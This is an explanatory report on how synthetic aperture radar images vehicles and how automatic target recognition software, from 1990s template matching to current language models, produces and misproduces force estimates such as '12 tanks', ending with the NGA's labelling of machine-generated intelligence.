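# Automated Military Intelligence from Radar Imagery and the Reliability of Machine-Made Force Estimates

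## How radar images of vehicles are made and what intelligence is drawn from them

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is a radar on a moving aircraft or satellite that combines many echoes into one detailed image of the ground. It illuminates the ground itself, at wavelengths that pass through cloud, so it works at night and in nearly any weather. Scientists had used it to observe the Earth for more than 30 years by 2013, when *A Tutorial on Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Moreira, Prats-Iraola and colleagues) explained its theory and uses. Armed forces use it to look for vehicles, ships and aircraft, and they increasingly pair it with automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds objects of interest in sensor data and names their type. The supply of images is growing fast. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 50 radar satellites a year and wants to build 100 a year by the end of 2027, mostly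 to meet demand from European militaries (Ruitenberg, *ICEYE to double radar-satellite capacity by late 2027 as demand surges*, 2026).

What reaches a commander at the end of all this is usually short. Suppose that a satellite images a wooded area at night and that the report on the image reads "12 tanks". Those two words contain five separate inferences:

1. Something stands at a given place that differs from the ground around it.
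2. It is a vehicle, and not a shed, a log pile or a chance cluster of bright echoes.
3. The vehicle is a tank, and not a truck or a troop carrier.
4. There are twelve of them, with none counted twice and none missed under the trees.
5. The twelve belong to a military unit of some size and kind.

Detection means finding something that looks like a vehicle at a given place in the image, and it covers the first two steps. Recognition assigns the object to a type, which can be broad (tank) or narrow (T-72). The count and the unit make up the force estimate, a judgement of how many weapons or units of each kind are in an area. Each step depends on the one before it, so a log pile mistaken for a vehicle can later be counted as a company's twelfth tank and used as evidence that the company is at full strength.

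The radar itself measures only the strength and timing of echoes, and most of the later trouble starts in how those become a picture.

### From echoes to an image

The radar sends pulses out to the side of its flight path and records the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the reflector. Two reflectors at slightly different distances appear separately if their delays differ by about 1/B or more, where B is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies in the pulse. Because the pulse travels out and back, a delay of 1/B corresponds to a difference in distance of c/(2B), where c is the speed of light. A bandwidth of 600 MHz gives a resolution of 25 cm. The radar can achieve this with a long pulse by sweeping the frequency during the pulse. Processing then compares the echo with the known sweep and compresses it into a narrow peak.

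Separating points along the flight path is harder. An ordinary antenna 3 metres long, working at a wavelength of 3.1 cm, has a beam about 7 km wide at a distance of 700 km, and echoes from all points in that strip at the same distance arrive together. SAR solves this by using the satellite's motion. As the satellite moves, its distance to each point on the ground changes by fractions of a wavelength from one pulse to the next, and the pattern of change differs from point to point. The receiver records the phase of every echo (where in its cycle the wave was on arrival), so software can later pick out each point's pattern. The resolution in this direction, called azimuth or cross-range, is λ/(2Δθ), where λ is the wavelength and Δθ is the angle through which the line of sight to the scene turns during the collection.

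In spotlight mode, the satellite keeps its beam on one place to make that angle larger. With a 3.1 cm wavelength and an angle of 0.062 radians (about three and a half degrees), the formula again gives 25 cm. At a distance of 700 km, the satellite must travel about 43 km along its orbit to cover that angle, which takes just under six seconds. *The Beautiful Equations*, a page of ICEYE's documentation, notes that distance appears in neither of the two formulas. A satellite can therefore, in principle, match the resolution of an aircraft a hundred times closer, although its echoes are far weaker.

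A pixel's brightness in a radar image comes from adding up the echoes of many pulses. In *FastSAR*, Singerman and Braun (2026) formed a 108-million-pixel image of the Pacific entrance of the Panama Canal from the raw echoes of 15,186 pulses sent by a satellite belonging to the company Umbra. For each pixel, the most exact method works out how far the antenna was from that spot at every pulse, reads the echo at the matching delay, removes the phase that a reflector there would have produced, and adds the result to a running sum. If a reflector is there, the contributions are in phase and the pixel is bright; otherwise they mostly cancel. One image requires 1.6 trillion such readings. Singerman and Braun's faster approximation takes three seconds on a rented graphics processor and costs about six hundredths of a US cent, so interpreting the images is now more expensive than making them.

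The sum assumes that nothing in the scene moves and that the ground is flat, and neither assumption holds for a wood with tanks in it.

### What a tank looks like

A tank hull measures roughly 7 by 3.6 metres. At 25 cm resolution, it covers about 28 by 14 pixels, or some 400 in total, about the size of a small icon on a computer screen.

A vehicle covers even fewer resolution cells on the ground than this, because the 25 cm range resolution is measured along the slanted line of sight. The ground resolution is that figure divided by the sine of the incidence angle, the angle between the line of sight and the vertical. At 30 degrees, which ICEYE uses to define the nominal ground resolution of its sharpest modes, 25 cm becomes 50 cm. A hull that points at the radar then covers 14 by 14 cells, and one that lies across the line of sight covers 28 by 7. Pixels can also be smaller than resolution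 cells. The Panama image has a bandwidth of 337 MHz, which gives a range resolution of about 44 cm, but its pixels are 36 cm apart, so counting pixels overstates how much independent information there is about a vehicle.

The tank's 400 pixels show a handful of bright points on a dim patch, and the points mark its corners and edges more than its shape. Smooth steel plate reflects a 3 cm radar wave much as a mirror reflects light, so a plate that faces away from the radar sends the energy elsewhere and looks dark. Where two or three surfaces meet at right angles, such as the turret and the deck, or the hull side and the ground, the wave bounces between them and returns straight to the radar, making a very bright spot. Paint, markings and surface colour do not show up. In *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models, the vehicles look different mainly because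 their size and structure change how they scatter the wave.

Some of the points do not belong to any part of the vehicle. *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality* (Doerry and Bickel, 2024), a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, includes an image of a tank that appears to have three gun barrels, though the real tank had one. The other two came from waves that bounced off the ground once or twice, arrived late, and so were recorded in the wrong pixels.

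Rotating a vehicle by a few degrees can change its radar image, because a corner that faced the radar may no longer do so and another appears bright instead. The same happens when the radar views the vehicle from a different depression angle (the angle below the horizontal). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, note that even small changes in either angle can alter which points dominate the image. Two images of the same T-72 can therefore differ more than an image of a T-72 and an image of something else. A photograph of a car from a slightly different side still looks like the car, so people who have only worked with photographs tend to expect radar images to be more consistent than they are. Recognition software also has difficulty with these changes. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured large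 losses of accuracy when the depression angle moved away from the angles used in training.

### Speckle

Grass, soil and leaves look grainy in radar images, an effect called speckle. Each resolution cell contains many small reflectors too close together to separate, and their waves add up in some cells and cancel in others, more or less at random. Doerry and Bickel stress that speckle is a real response from the ground, not a fault of the receiver, so a stronger transmitter does not reduce it.

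Speckle matters for detection because it produces bright pixels by chance. In fully developed speckle, a pixel's amplitude follows a Rayleigh distribution, so its power exceeds ten times the average with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If an image the size of the Panama one showed only uniform grass, it would still contain around 4,900 such pixels. Real clutter (the echoes from everything that is not the target) is less uniform and produces more of them. A vehicle produces several bright pixels close together rather than an isolated one, and detection software looks for this among other things.

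Averaging several images of the same place smooths the grain if their speckle patterns are independent. A satellite that passes once provides only one collection. Splitting that collection into parts and averaging the resulting images can also smooth the grain, but each part covers a smaller angle Δθ or a smaller bandwidth, so the resolution is worse.

### Layover and shadow

SAR positions a reflector by its distance from the radar. The top of a tall object is closer than its base to a radar looking down from the side, so it appears nearer the radar in the image, as if the object had fallen towards the sensor. This effect, called layover, shifts the top of an object of height h by about h × tan ψ on the ground, where ψ is the depression angle. Behind the object, where the beam cannot reach, lies a black shadow of length h / tan ψ. A steeper view lengthens the layover and shortens the shadow,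 and Doerry and Bickel treat the choice of angle as a trade-off between the two.

The shadow is often the most readable part of a vehicle because it traces a silhouette, which the bright points do not. Shaya cites an earlier experiment by Heiligers and Huizing in which software identified vehicles correctly 77% of the time from their shadows alone. The experiment used MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles. But the standard MSTAR test uses images taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees, where a vehicle 2.2 metres tall casts a shadow about 8 metres long, longer than its hull. At 60 degrees, which corresponds roughly to an incidence angle of 30 degrees, the shadow shrinks to 1.3 metres, or two or three cells. A steep satellite image therefore shows much less shadow, and the 77% figure probably does not apply to it.

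Calm water and asphalt reflect almost nothing back to the radar, so they appear black in the image and can be mistaken for shadow. Shadows all point directly away from the radar, and *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) uses that direction to distinguish them from water and asphalt.

Trees also make vehicles harder to find, because a 3 cm wave scatters off leaves and twigs, and little of it gets through a closed canopy and back. The radar can therefore see through cloud but not forest. In a wood, a satellite like this can find only the tanks in clearings, on forest tracks or along the edge. *ATRNet-STAR* adds that the shadow of nearby trees can cover a vehicle and weaken its echo, and that the layover of trees adds echoes that don't come from the vehicle.

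For trees 15 metres tall, treated as solid, the formulas give a shadow of 26 metres and a layover of about 9 metres at a depression angle of 30 degrees. Trees on the radar's side of a clearing cast the shadow into it, and those on the far side lay over towards the radar. At 60 degrees the two distances swap. In both cases, shadow or layover covers all the ground in a clearing less than about 35 metres deep. Wind also smears the foliage across the image, as Doerry and Bickel show with pictures of the same trees on a calm and a windy day.

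### Moving vehicles appear in the wrong place

Processing sorts reflectors by their distance and by how fast that distance changes. This works well for stationary ground. A point a distance x ahead of the radar's broadside direction approaches at a rate of about Vx/R, where V is the speed of the satellite and R is the distance to the scene, so the rate determines x.

A vehicle driving towards the radar adds its own speed to the rate at which the two approach each other, and the processing cannot separate the vehicle's motion from the radar's. If R is the distance to the vehicle, v is the vehicle's speed along the line of sight and V is the radar's speed, the vehicle appears displaced by R × v / V, at the position where a parked object would have the same rate. For a satellite 700 km away moving at 7.6 km/s, a line-of-sight speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h) shifts the vehicle by about 460 metres. The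 shift is similar from an aircraft, which is closer but also slower. At a range of 10 km and an aircraft speed of 100 m/s, the same vehicle is shifted by 500 metres.

Singerman and Braun report that the satellite was 738 km from the scene in their Panama image. By the same formula, each metre per second of motion along the line of sight shifts an object's position in that image by about 100 metres, so a ship moving through the canal could appear on the bank. Motion across the line of sight instead smears the vehicle into a streak.

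If the twelve tanks are driving in a column along a forest road, they may appear as faint streaks among the trees several hundred metres away, while the road looks empty. Their shadows can help locate them because a shadow stays close to the vehicle's true position. ICEYE has measured a ship's speed from the offset between its image and its shadow. This method requires a visible shadow and an analyst or program that can match it to the right vehicle, which is difficult in woodland. In practice, a vehicle count from a single SAR image mostly covers parked vehicles.

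### Radar and optical images for a human reader

Anyone can begin to read an optical satellite image, but optical satellites fail at night and under cloud, and armies time their movements accordingly. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works in both conditions. It also illuminates the scene from a known direction, so the geometry of every shadow is known in advance, whereas shadows in an optical image depend on the time of day and season.

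Umbra's *Image Interpretation*, a guide for the company's customers, warns that radar's side-looking view can make objects look squashed or enlarged, or hide them altogether, and that interpreting the images can take specialised knowledge. It recommends turning images so that the shadows fall downwards. People are used to light from above, so an open-pit mine in the guide looks like a hill when the shadows point up. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026), an analyst may need months of training and years of practice to learn to tell types of military vehicle apart in SAR images. This difficulty is much of the reason for wanting software to identify the vehicles.

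What an analyst can learn from an image depends on its quality, which the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency rates on a scale from 0 to 9. Doerry and Bickel reprint the criteria for radar. At level 4 an analyst can detect a convoy, and at level 5 a battery of towed guns from the pattern in which it has deployed. At level 6 an analyst can tell wheeled from tracked vehicles, and at level 7 a tracked troop carrier with a turret from a medium tank.

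On this scale, analysts can identify a convoy two levels before they can tell whether a vehicle in it has tracks. Human analysts read the spacing, the road and the setting, and often know that they are looking at a military formation before they know what is in it. ATR software generally starts from the single object and may never use the setting at all. Several of the scale's vehicle criteria, including the one for wheels and tracks, also specify that the vehicles are "in garrison". An analyst knows roughly what ought to be parked in a barracks, but not what to expect in a wood at night.

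### Counting what is right and wrong

Checking a report like "12 tanks" requires a few terms. In an invented example, the wood actually held 10 tanks and 20 trucks, and the software produced 30 reports.

| On the ground | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Truck | 3 | 15 | 2 | 20 |
| No vehicle | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| All reports | 12 | 18 | | |

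Recall is the share of real objects of a type that the system reports as that type. For tanks it is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of the system's reports of a type that are correct, which for tanks is 8 out of 12, or 67%. A false alarm is a reported target where there is none. The table has three, one of them reported as a tank. The three trucks reported as tanks are recognition errors, because a real vehicle was there each time. The software detected 27 of the 30 vehicles, or 90%, including those it misidentified, so it did better at detection than at recognition.

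Definitions of these terms vary slightly. Zhou and colleagues list a false alarm rate that divides the number of false alarms by the number of cases with no target. That works for a fixed set of test images. On open ground, however, the number of empty places the software correctly ignored depends on how finely the area is divided, so false alarms per square kilometre is a more useful measure.

The total can also be more accurate than the entries behind it. If the wood had held twelve tanks, and the software had missed four of them and made the same four mistakes, the report of "12 tanks" would have been exactly right even though a third of its entries were wrong. If all ten tanks had left the day before, the same three trucks and one patch of clutter would still have produced a report of four tanks. Recall for tanks would then be undefined because there would be no tanks to find, and precision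 would be zero, although the software had not changed.

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing what was really on the ground. Testers on a range know this because they parked the vehicles themselves. Whoever receives the report on the wood has only the figure of 12, and has to take the recall and precision from tests on other vehicles, in other places, imaged from other angles.

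## How software finds a vehicle in a radar image and names its type

An image that covers 10 by 10 km at half a metre per pixel has 400 million pixels, and a tank fills about a hundred of them. Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) point out in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* that programs that compare every part of an image with every known vehicle in every orientation tend to need prohibitive amounts of processing. Recognition systems therefore start with a test that needs little processing and discards nearly all of the image.

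MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which develops technology for the US military, set out the classic design in 1993. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, describe three stages:

1. Prescreening looks for pixels that are much brighter than the ground around them.
2. Discrimination examines the area around each bright spot and rejects those that look natural, such as trees.
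3. Classification compares the remaining objects with stored images of known vehicles. It rejects buildings and other man-made clutter, and names the type of whatever is left.

Early papers often used "detection" to mean prescreening alone, while Zhou and colleagues note that the word now usually covers discrimination too. But in the Lincoln design, a shed can pass both stages, so the software determines whether an object is a vehicle only when it tries to name the type.

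### Prescreening

A constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector sets a brightness threshold for each pixel from its surroundings, because a wood is brighter than a meadow and a single threshold that suited the meadow would flag much of the wood. The detector calculates each threshold by averaging the power of N pixels in a ring around the pixel under test and multiplying this average by a factor α. A gap between the pixel and the ring, called the guard area, keeps the vehicle's own echoes out of the average.

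The factor comes from the statistics of speckle. On uniform ground the power of a pixel follows an exponential distribution, so it exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T/μ), where μ is the true mean. If the detector knew μ, a false-alarm probability of one in a million would require α = ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. It has only the ring's average, m, which is sometimes too low. The false-alarm probability is therefore the average of e^(−αm/μ) over all the values that m can take. Since m is the sum of N independent pixels divided by N, this expression splits into N factors, each with an average of 1/(1 + α/N). Multiplying them gives

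Pfa = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

and solving for the factor gives

α = N (Pfa^(−1/N) − 1).

With N = 100 and Pfa = 10⁻⁶, α is about 14.8, which is higher than 13.8 because the mean has to be estimated. A ring of only 16 pixels would need a factor of 21.9 and would miss more faint vehicles.

The 10 by 10 km image has 4 × 10⁸ pixels, so at a false-alarm rate of one in a million per pixel, the detector would report about 400 candidates even if the image showed only uniform grass.

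Real ground produces more false alarms. On 5 square kilometres of test terrain, Novak and colleagues got about 30 per square kilometre, which would be 3,000 for the whole 10 by 10 km area, though they had deliberately set the threshold low to catch most of the vehicles. Their two-parameter rule allowed for uneven ground by subtracting the local mean from a pixel's amplitude and dividing the result by the local standard deviation. Despite the detector's name, this rule keeps the false-alarm rate constant only if the clutter follows a normal distribution, which it typically does not at high resolution.

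Vehicles parked close together cause a different problem, because one vehicle's brightness can raise the threshold for detecting another. Suppose one of the 100 pixels in the ring belongs to a neighbouring truck and is 1,000 times brighter than the ground. The ring's average rises elevenfold, and the threshold goes from about 15 times the ground's brightness to about 163 times. The detector then misses a tank whose brightest pixel is 100 times brighter than the ground. Weatherwax (2005) writes in *An Improved Method for Detection of Stationary Targets* that the Lincoln detector works very well when targets are a reasonable distance apart or the clutter is not too severe. A tank company parked tightly along the edge of a wood may meet neither condition.

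### Discrimination

The prescreener groups neighbouring bright pixels and cuts out a square about 37 metres wide around each group. The discriminator then slides and turns a vehicle-sized rectangle over this square until it encloses the most energy. The rectangle's final placement gives the object's position and orientation.

Next the software takes three measurements. The first is how much the brightness varies within the rectangle, and the second is the share of the power that comes from the brightest 5% of pixels. Both tend to be higher for vehicles than for vegetation. The third, the fractal dimension, measures how tightly the bright pixels cluster. The software takes the 50 brightest pixels and counts how many boxes of 2 by 2 pixels it needs to cover them. The dimension is then log₂(50 / number of boxes). For a tree in the Lincoln images, the bright pixels were scattered and needed 41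 boxes, which gives 0.29. The roof of a house needed 21, which gives 1.25. A companion article, *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* by Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka, reports 20 boxes for a vehicle, which gives 1.32. The fractal dimension separates vehicles from trees easily but hardly at all from roofs, so most buildings go on to the classifier.

The discriminator combines an object's measurements into a distance from the average of a set of known vehicles, and rejects the object if it lies too far away. It is trained only on vehicles, because clutter can be almost anything. Kreithen and colleagues found that five measurements worked better than twelve, because the vehicles in a test differ somewhat from those used in training, and each extra measurement is another way a real vehicle can look unusual. Crews also change their vehicles' radar signatures with mud, foliage and netting, or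 by opening the hatches.

### Matching against templates

The oldest way to name a vehicle's type is to compare the object with stored images. The 1993 system held 72 templates for each vehicle, one for every 5 degrees of rotation, and each template was the average of five images taken a degree apart. The software scored the object against the templates and chose the best match. If no score reached 0.7, it labelled the object clutter.

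Novak and colleagues tested this three-stage system on 162 images of vehicles under radar camouflage. About 70% passed all three stages, and the classifier gave 85% of these the right type, so the system found and correctly named about 60% of the camouflaged vehicles. In every naming error, the classifier called something else a troop carrier. It did this with 11% of the tanks and 13% of the howitzers that reached it, and with 14% of the clutter, although that was only about two objects. Errors like these would inflate the count of troop carriers and lower the counts of tanks and howitzers.

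The result also depended on an unusually capable radar, which sent and received waves oscillating both horizontally and vertically. Combining these channels reduces speckle. Using only the horizontal channel, with the same number of false alarms, cut the share of camouflaged vehicles that survived from 70% to 24%. The radar that made the MSTAR images had only that one channel.

Four years later, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, tested a successor on images from the programme that produced MSTAR. The system subtracted each template from the object pixel by pixel, averaged the squared differences, and chose the template with the smallest average, or mean squared error. If even the smallest error was too large, it answered "unknown". The library held ten vehicle types. The test used other vehicles of three of those types, and two types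 not in the library, for which "unknown" was the right answer.

Accuracy fell sharply as resolution became coarser, from 93.9% at 0.3 metres to 84.1% at 0.5 metres and 45.4% at 1 metre, where a tank hull covers only about 7 by 4 cells. Sharpening the 1-metre images to roughly 0.5 metres raised their accuracy to 73.4%. In a related test at 1 metre, the best match was correct in 47.8% of cases, but the correct type was among the five best matches in 95.4%. Software can therefore produce a useful shortlist from an image too coarse to identify a single type reliably, and a report that names only the best match omits the other likely types.

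Both tests measured how the whole chain performed:

| After | False alarms per km², 1993 | Camouflaged vehicles kept, 1993 | False alarms per km², 1997 | Vehicles kept, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreening | 30 | 82% | 30 | 95% |
| Discrimination | 3 | 75% | 1 | 90% |
| Classification | 0.3 | 70% | 0.1 | 80% |

The two columns can't be compared to measure progress between the years, because in 1997 the vehicles had no camouflage and the images were coarser. In both columns, each stage removes most of the false alarms but also loses some real vehicles, and no later stage can recover a vehicle that prescreening missed. Over 100 square kilometres, even the lowest false-alarm rate leaves about ten false vehicles, nearly as many as the "12 tanks" in the report. Image analysts reviewed each of the 1997 system's results before it went to a commander, and they could see which templates had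 matched best.

A set of 72 templates covers only one depression angle and one configuration of the vehicle, so covering ten depression angles would take 720. In 1997, the software labeled a T-72 with fuel drums on its rear "unknown" in 39 of 255 images, because the T-72 in the library had none. Model matching addresses this by computing the templates from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle. A program calculates how radar waves would reflect from the vehicle at the required angle and configuration, then compares the predicted image with the real one. This works even for angles at which no radar has imaged the vehicle, but its accuracy depends on how well the model reproduces the real vehicle's plates, gaps and loose equipment.

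### Scattering centres

Software can compare bright points instead of whole images. It describes the object as a short list of scattering centres, each with a position and a strength. More detailed versions also include how the echo varies with frequency and viewing angle, which depends on the shape of the reflecting part. The software then looks for the vehicle whose known or calculated points fit best.

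Matching bright points is useful because a point can correspond to an actual part of the vehicle. In the 1997 images, a truck has one very bright return at a corner of its load bed, where two walls meet the floor. A radar with several polarisation channels can also narrow down the kind of part, because an echo that has bounced twice, as in a corner between two plates, differs in polarisation from one that has bounced once or three times. But the points change as the vehicle turns, and a branch or a net can hide some of them, so the match has to allow for missing and extra points, and more vehicle types will fit as that allowance grows.

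### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network replaces these hand-made descriptions with ones it learns from labelled chips, which are small images cut out around single objects. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the chip. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels and adds up the results, so each grid produces a map of where a simple pattern occurs, such as an edge or a bright spot. Later layers do the same to these maps and respond to arrangements of spots over larger areas. The last layer produces one score for each vehicle type. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct label, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of chips.

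Similar networks can also perform the first two stages, drawing boxes around objects and scoring them in one pass. Raising the score threshold still reduces false alarms but increases missed vehicles. No formula connects that threshold to a false-alarm rate, as one does for CFAR when its assumptions hold, so testers have to measure the rate on images similar to those the system will process.

The designers of the 1993 system knew what fractal dimension measures, but nobody chooses what a neural network measures, and it may rely on something other than the vehicle. In MSTAR, a vehicle's type correlates strongly with the place where the radar imaged it, so a network can identify the type from the grass in the background.

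### SARATR-X and learning without labels

Networks need many labelled chips, and few people can label them. A foundation model needs fewer because it learns first from a large, varied collection of unlabelled images and then from a few labelled ones. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first such model for recognising targets in SAR images. They gathered 186,600 images from 14 public datasets. Most show ships, aircraft, bridges and oil tanks. About a quarter (46,096) show vehicles, and at least 21,168 of those are simulated.

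SARATR-X learns by masked image modelling, which works as follows:

1. The program divides an image into small patches and hides some of them.
2. An encoder, the part that will later do the recognising, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the decoder, uses these numbers to predict what the hidden patches contain.
4. The program compares the prediction with the real content and adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the difference.
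5. After many rounds over the whole collection, the developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.
6. They train a small classifier on the encoder's output, using a few labelled chips.

Training needs no labels until the last step. To predict a hidden patch of an image, the encoder has to learn regularities, for example that a cluster of bright points usually has a shadow on the side away from the radar.

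Speckle makes this harder because it is random, so training a network to predict it is wasted effort. Li and colleagues therefore have the network predict edges instead of pixel values. For each pixel, the program takes the average brightness on two opposite sides and calculates the logarithm of their ratio, once horizontally and once vertically. It uses ratios because speckle fluctuates in proportion to brightness. A step from 10 to 20 in the grass has the same ratio as a step from 1,000 to 2,000 on a steel hull, but the difference on the hull is a hundred times larger. If the program used differences, speckle on bright metal would obscure the real edges. The program repeats the calculation with windows of three sizes to suit small and large objects.

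To see what each ingredient contributed, they froze the encoder and trained only a small classifier on 25 types of vehicle, ship and aircraft, with five labelled images of each:

| What the encoder learned from | What it predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Pixels | 53.0% |
| SAR images | Pixels | 64.9% |
| Photographs, then SAR images | Pixels | 71.5% |
| SAR images | Edges | 76.0% |
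| Photographs, then SAR images | Edges | 76.5% |

The finished model uses both photographs and edges, but once the network predicts edges, training on photographs raises the score by only half a point. With ten labelled images per type, it lowers the score by 0.3 points. The type of encoder matters more. A convolutional network that learned from photographs and then SAR images, and predicted pixels, reached 54.7%, compared with 71.5% for the encoder in SARATR-X. Li and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the way the convolutional network shrinks the image from layer to layer, which can erase a small target.

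On MSTAR's ten vehicles, SARATR-X reached 85.2% accuracy with one labelled image per type and 95.9% with five. Several methods that used no unlabelled images scored below 50% with one. Li and colleagues removed the test images from the unlabelled collection but left in MSTAR's training images, so the encoder had already been trained on unlabelled images of the vehicles it later had to identify. An army that wants to recognise a new enemy vehicle from one labelled image may not have hundreds of unlabelled images of it.

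A newer model allows a rough comparison with SARATR-X. In *SARVLM*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on SAR images paired with written descriptions, and for one test they excluded MSTAR and two related vehicle datasets from that training. A simple classifier added to this encoder reached 86.55% on MSTAR, but it learned from all 2,747 labelled training images. The two designs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the gap suggests that earlier exposure to the same vehicles accounts for a good part of SARATR-X's result. Ma and colleagues also had their model choose among written descriptions of the ten vehicle types without training it for that task. The right type was among its top five guesses 60.45% of the time, compared with 50% for picking five types at random.

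### Language models that describe a chip

The newest systems use a language model to write their answers in sentences. An image encoder turns patches of the chip into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these into the form in which the language model receives words. The model then generates its answer piece by piece. Ramirez and colleagues adapted a general model of this kind to MSTAR by training 4.2 million added weights, about 0.06% of the total. The 11 labels were ten vehicles and SLICY, a test object made of simple geometric shapes. The training chips came from a depression angle of 17 degrees and the 2,778 test chips from 15 degrees. Accuracy averaged 95.8% over five snapshots of the model saved during training, and ranged from 92.6% to 98.2%.

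An ordinary classifier can only choose from its list of types, but this model builds names from fragments and can output ones that don't exist. By the end of training it had produced "D-72", "D-214" and "DMP-28", apparently by mixing pieces of D7 (a bulldozer), T-72 and BMP-2. Such errors were rare, and a reader who knows the vehicles would spot them.

Errors in longer answers are harder to spot. In a second experiment, the model learned one fixed caption for each type, such as "BMP-2, a tracked amphibious infantry fighting vehicle". Accuracy was 97.7%, and when the model was wrong, it almost always wrote another type's caption word for word. If it mistook a BMP-2 for a BTR-70, the most common confusion in the first experiment, it would describe the vehicle as a wheeled personnel carrier, with nothing in the sentence to suggest doubt. A reader could take "wheeled" for a separate observation,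 when the model wrote it only because it is part of the BTR-70 caption. When Ramirez and colleagues asked the model directly whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, it nearly always recited a caption instead of answering.

The caption also names only one vehicle type, so a reader can't tell how close the decision was. A classifier's scores would show this, for example by giving 51% to BMP-2 and 49% to BTR-70. The language model still has scores for each word, and Ramirez and colleagues suggest using them in future tests, but they don't appear in the caption.

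### Looking up similar examples

*SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model consult stored examples. The system converts half of a set of 14,108 MSTAR chips into lists of numbers and stores each list with the vehicle's type, dimensions and viewing angles. It converts each new chip in the same way, finds the five stored chips with the most similar numbers, and passes those chips and their data to the language model.

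This is close to template matching, but with a learned measure of similarity instead of squared pixel differences. Users can still add a new vehicle to the library without retraining the whole model, and analysts can look at the retrieved chips, as they could with the templates in 1997.

The library barely improved how accurately the model named the vehicle type. The model was correct on 99.24% of chips with the library and 99.04% without it, a difference of about 14 chips in 7,054. Both figures are so high partly because a random split put very similar images of the same vehicles in the library and the test set. The most similar chip in the library showed the right type only 77.72% of the time, so the model must often have named the type correctly when that chip showed the wrong one. The retrieved chips are therefore a poor guide to why the model answered as it did.

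The model also estimates vehicle dimensions. Its average error for length was 7.9 cm, although the resolution of the MSTAR images is about 30 cm. Most likely, the model identifies the type and gives the length it learned for that type. If so, the length is not independent evidence for the type, though an analyst who reads "T-72, length 6.9 metres" might take it that way. For height, the average error was 80 cm, worse than the 44 cm from random guesses weighted by how common each vehicle is. Looking up the height of the type the model had named would have given almost no error. The dimensions in an answer can therefore repeat the identification or be inconsistent with it, and the wording does not show which.

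### Asking for a count

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *SARChat-Bench-2M*, tested whether language models can count objects in SAR images. They built about two million questions and answers from existing SAR datasets, trained 16 models on them, and scored the models on six kinds of task. The model that counted best, an 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5, scored 97.25% on naming objects but 74.14% on counting them. The models also had to draw a box around each object. The best model's counting score fell to 52.17% when a correct answer required each box to overlap the true one by at least half (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). In many cases, then, the model gave the right number but could not accurately show where the objects were. These are small models, and larger current ones may count better.

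The overall scores hide this weakness because they weight each task by its number of questions, and the easier tasks have more. InternVL2.5 scored 92.79 overall, and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 88.99 despite scoring only 20.66% on counting.

The category names also need checking. One of the six categories in Ma and colleagues' data is "tank", with more than 24,000 training examples. Almost all have roughly square outlines, and two of the source datasets label oil tanks, so the examples are almost certainly storage tanks. Another source dataset contains military vehicles from MSTAR, and the only category that fits them is "car". If asked to count the tanks in an image, a model trained on this data would probably count storage tanks and leave out T-72 battle tanks.

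## Machine-generated intelligence and the systems that produce it

If software labels a row of storage tanks as a tank company, any analyst who looks at the image will see the mistake. It reaches a commander only if nobody checks the image, which depends on how the army uses the software.

Machine-generated intelligence is an intelligence product that software makes and sends out without review by a human analyst. Two other uses of ATR can produce the same report, such as "12 tanks", but both involve an analyst. In cueing, the software marks places in an image, and an analyst looks at each one and decides what is there. In a machine-assisted report, the analyst reads the image and writes the text, using software for tasks such as measuring a hull or finding similar images.

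Cueing and machine-generated intelligence differ in what happens to errors. If the software mistakes a log pile for a tank, with cueing the analyst loses perhaps half a minute rejecting it, whereas with machine-generated intelligence the commander receives a count that is one tank too high. Cueing protects much less against missed vehicles, because finding them would require somebody to read the rest of the image, which the software is meant to make unnecessary.

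### Five hundred detections and one click

Suppose software lists 500 vehicles in a day's images, and an analyst scrolls through the list for a minute and clicks "approve all". A person has taken part, but has spent an average of 0.12 seconds on each vehicle. Looking at each one for 30 seconds would have taken more than four hours.

A workable test is whether someone able to read the image looked at each reported object and could have removed or renamed it before the report went out. The click fails this test, so the 500 detections are machine-generated intelligence. The analyst's responsibility for the list matters if something goes wrong later, but accepting it doesn't reveal any errors.

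Checking a random sample of detections is better than approving the list without checking it, but it leaves a good deal of doubt. If 55 of the 500 detections were wrong, a sample of 25 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. Sampling also can't reveal missed vehicles, since they aren't on the list.

### The label "machine-generated GEOINT"

In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), announced that the agency had begun to mark intelligence products made entirely by machine. Each has a standard border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence, which comes from images and map data. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Whitworth wanted readers such as combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know when a product "has not been touched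 by human hands", so that they could judge the risk and ask questions.

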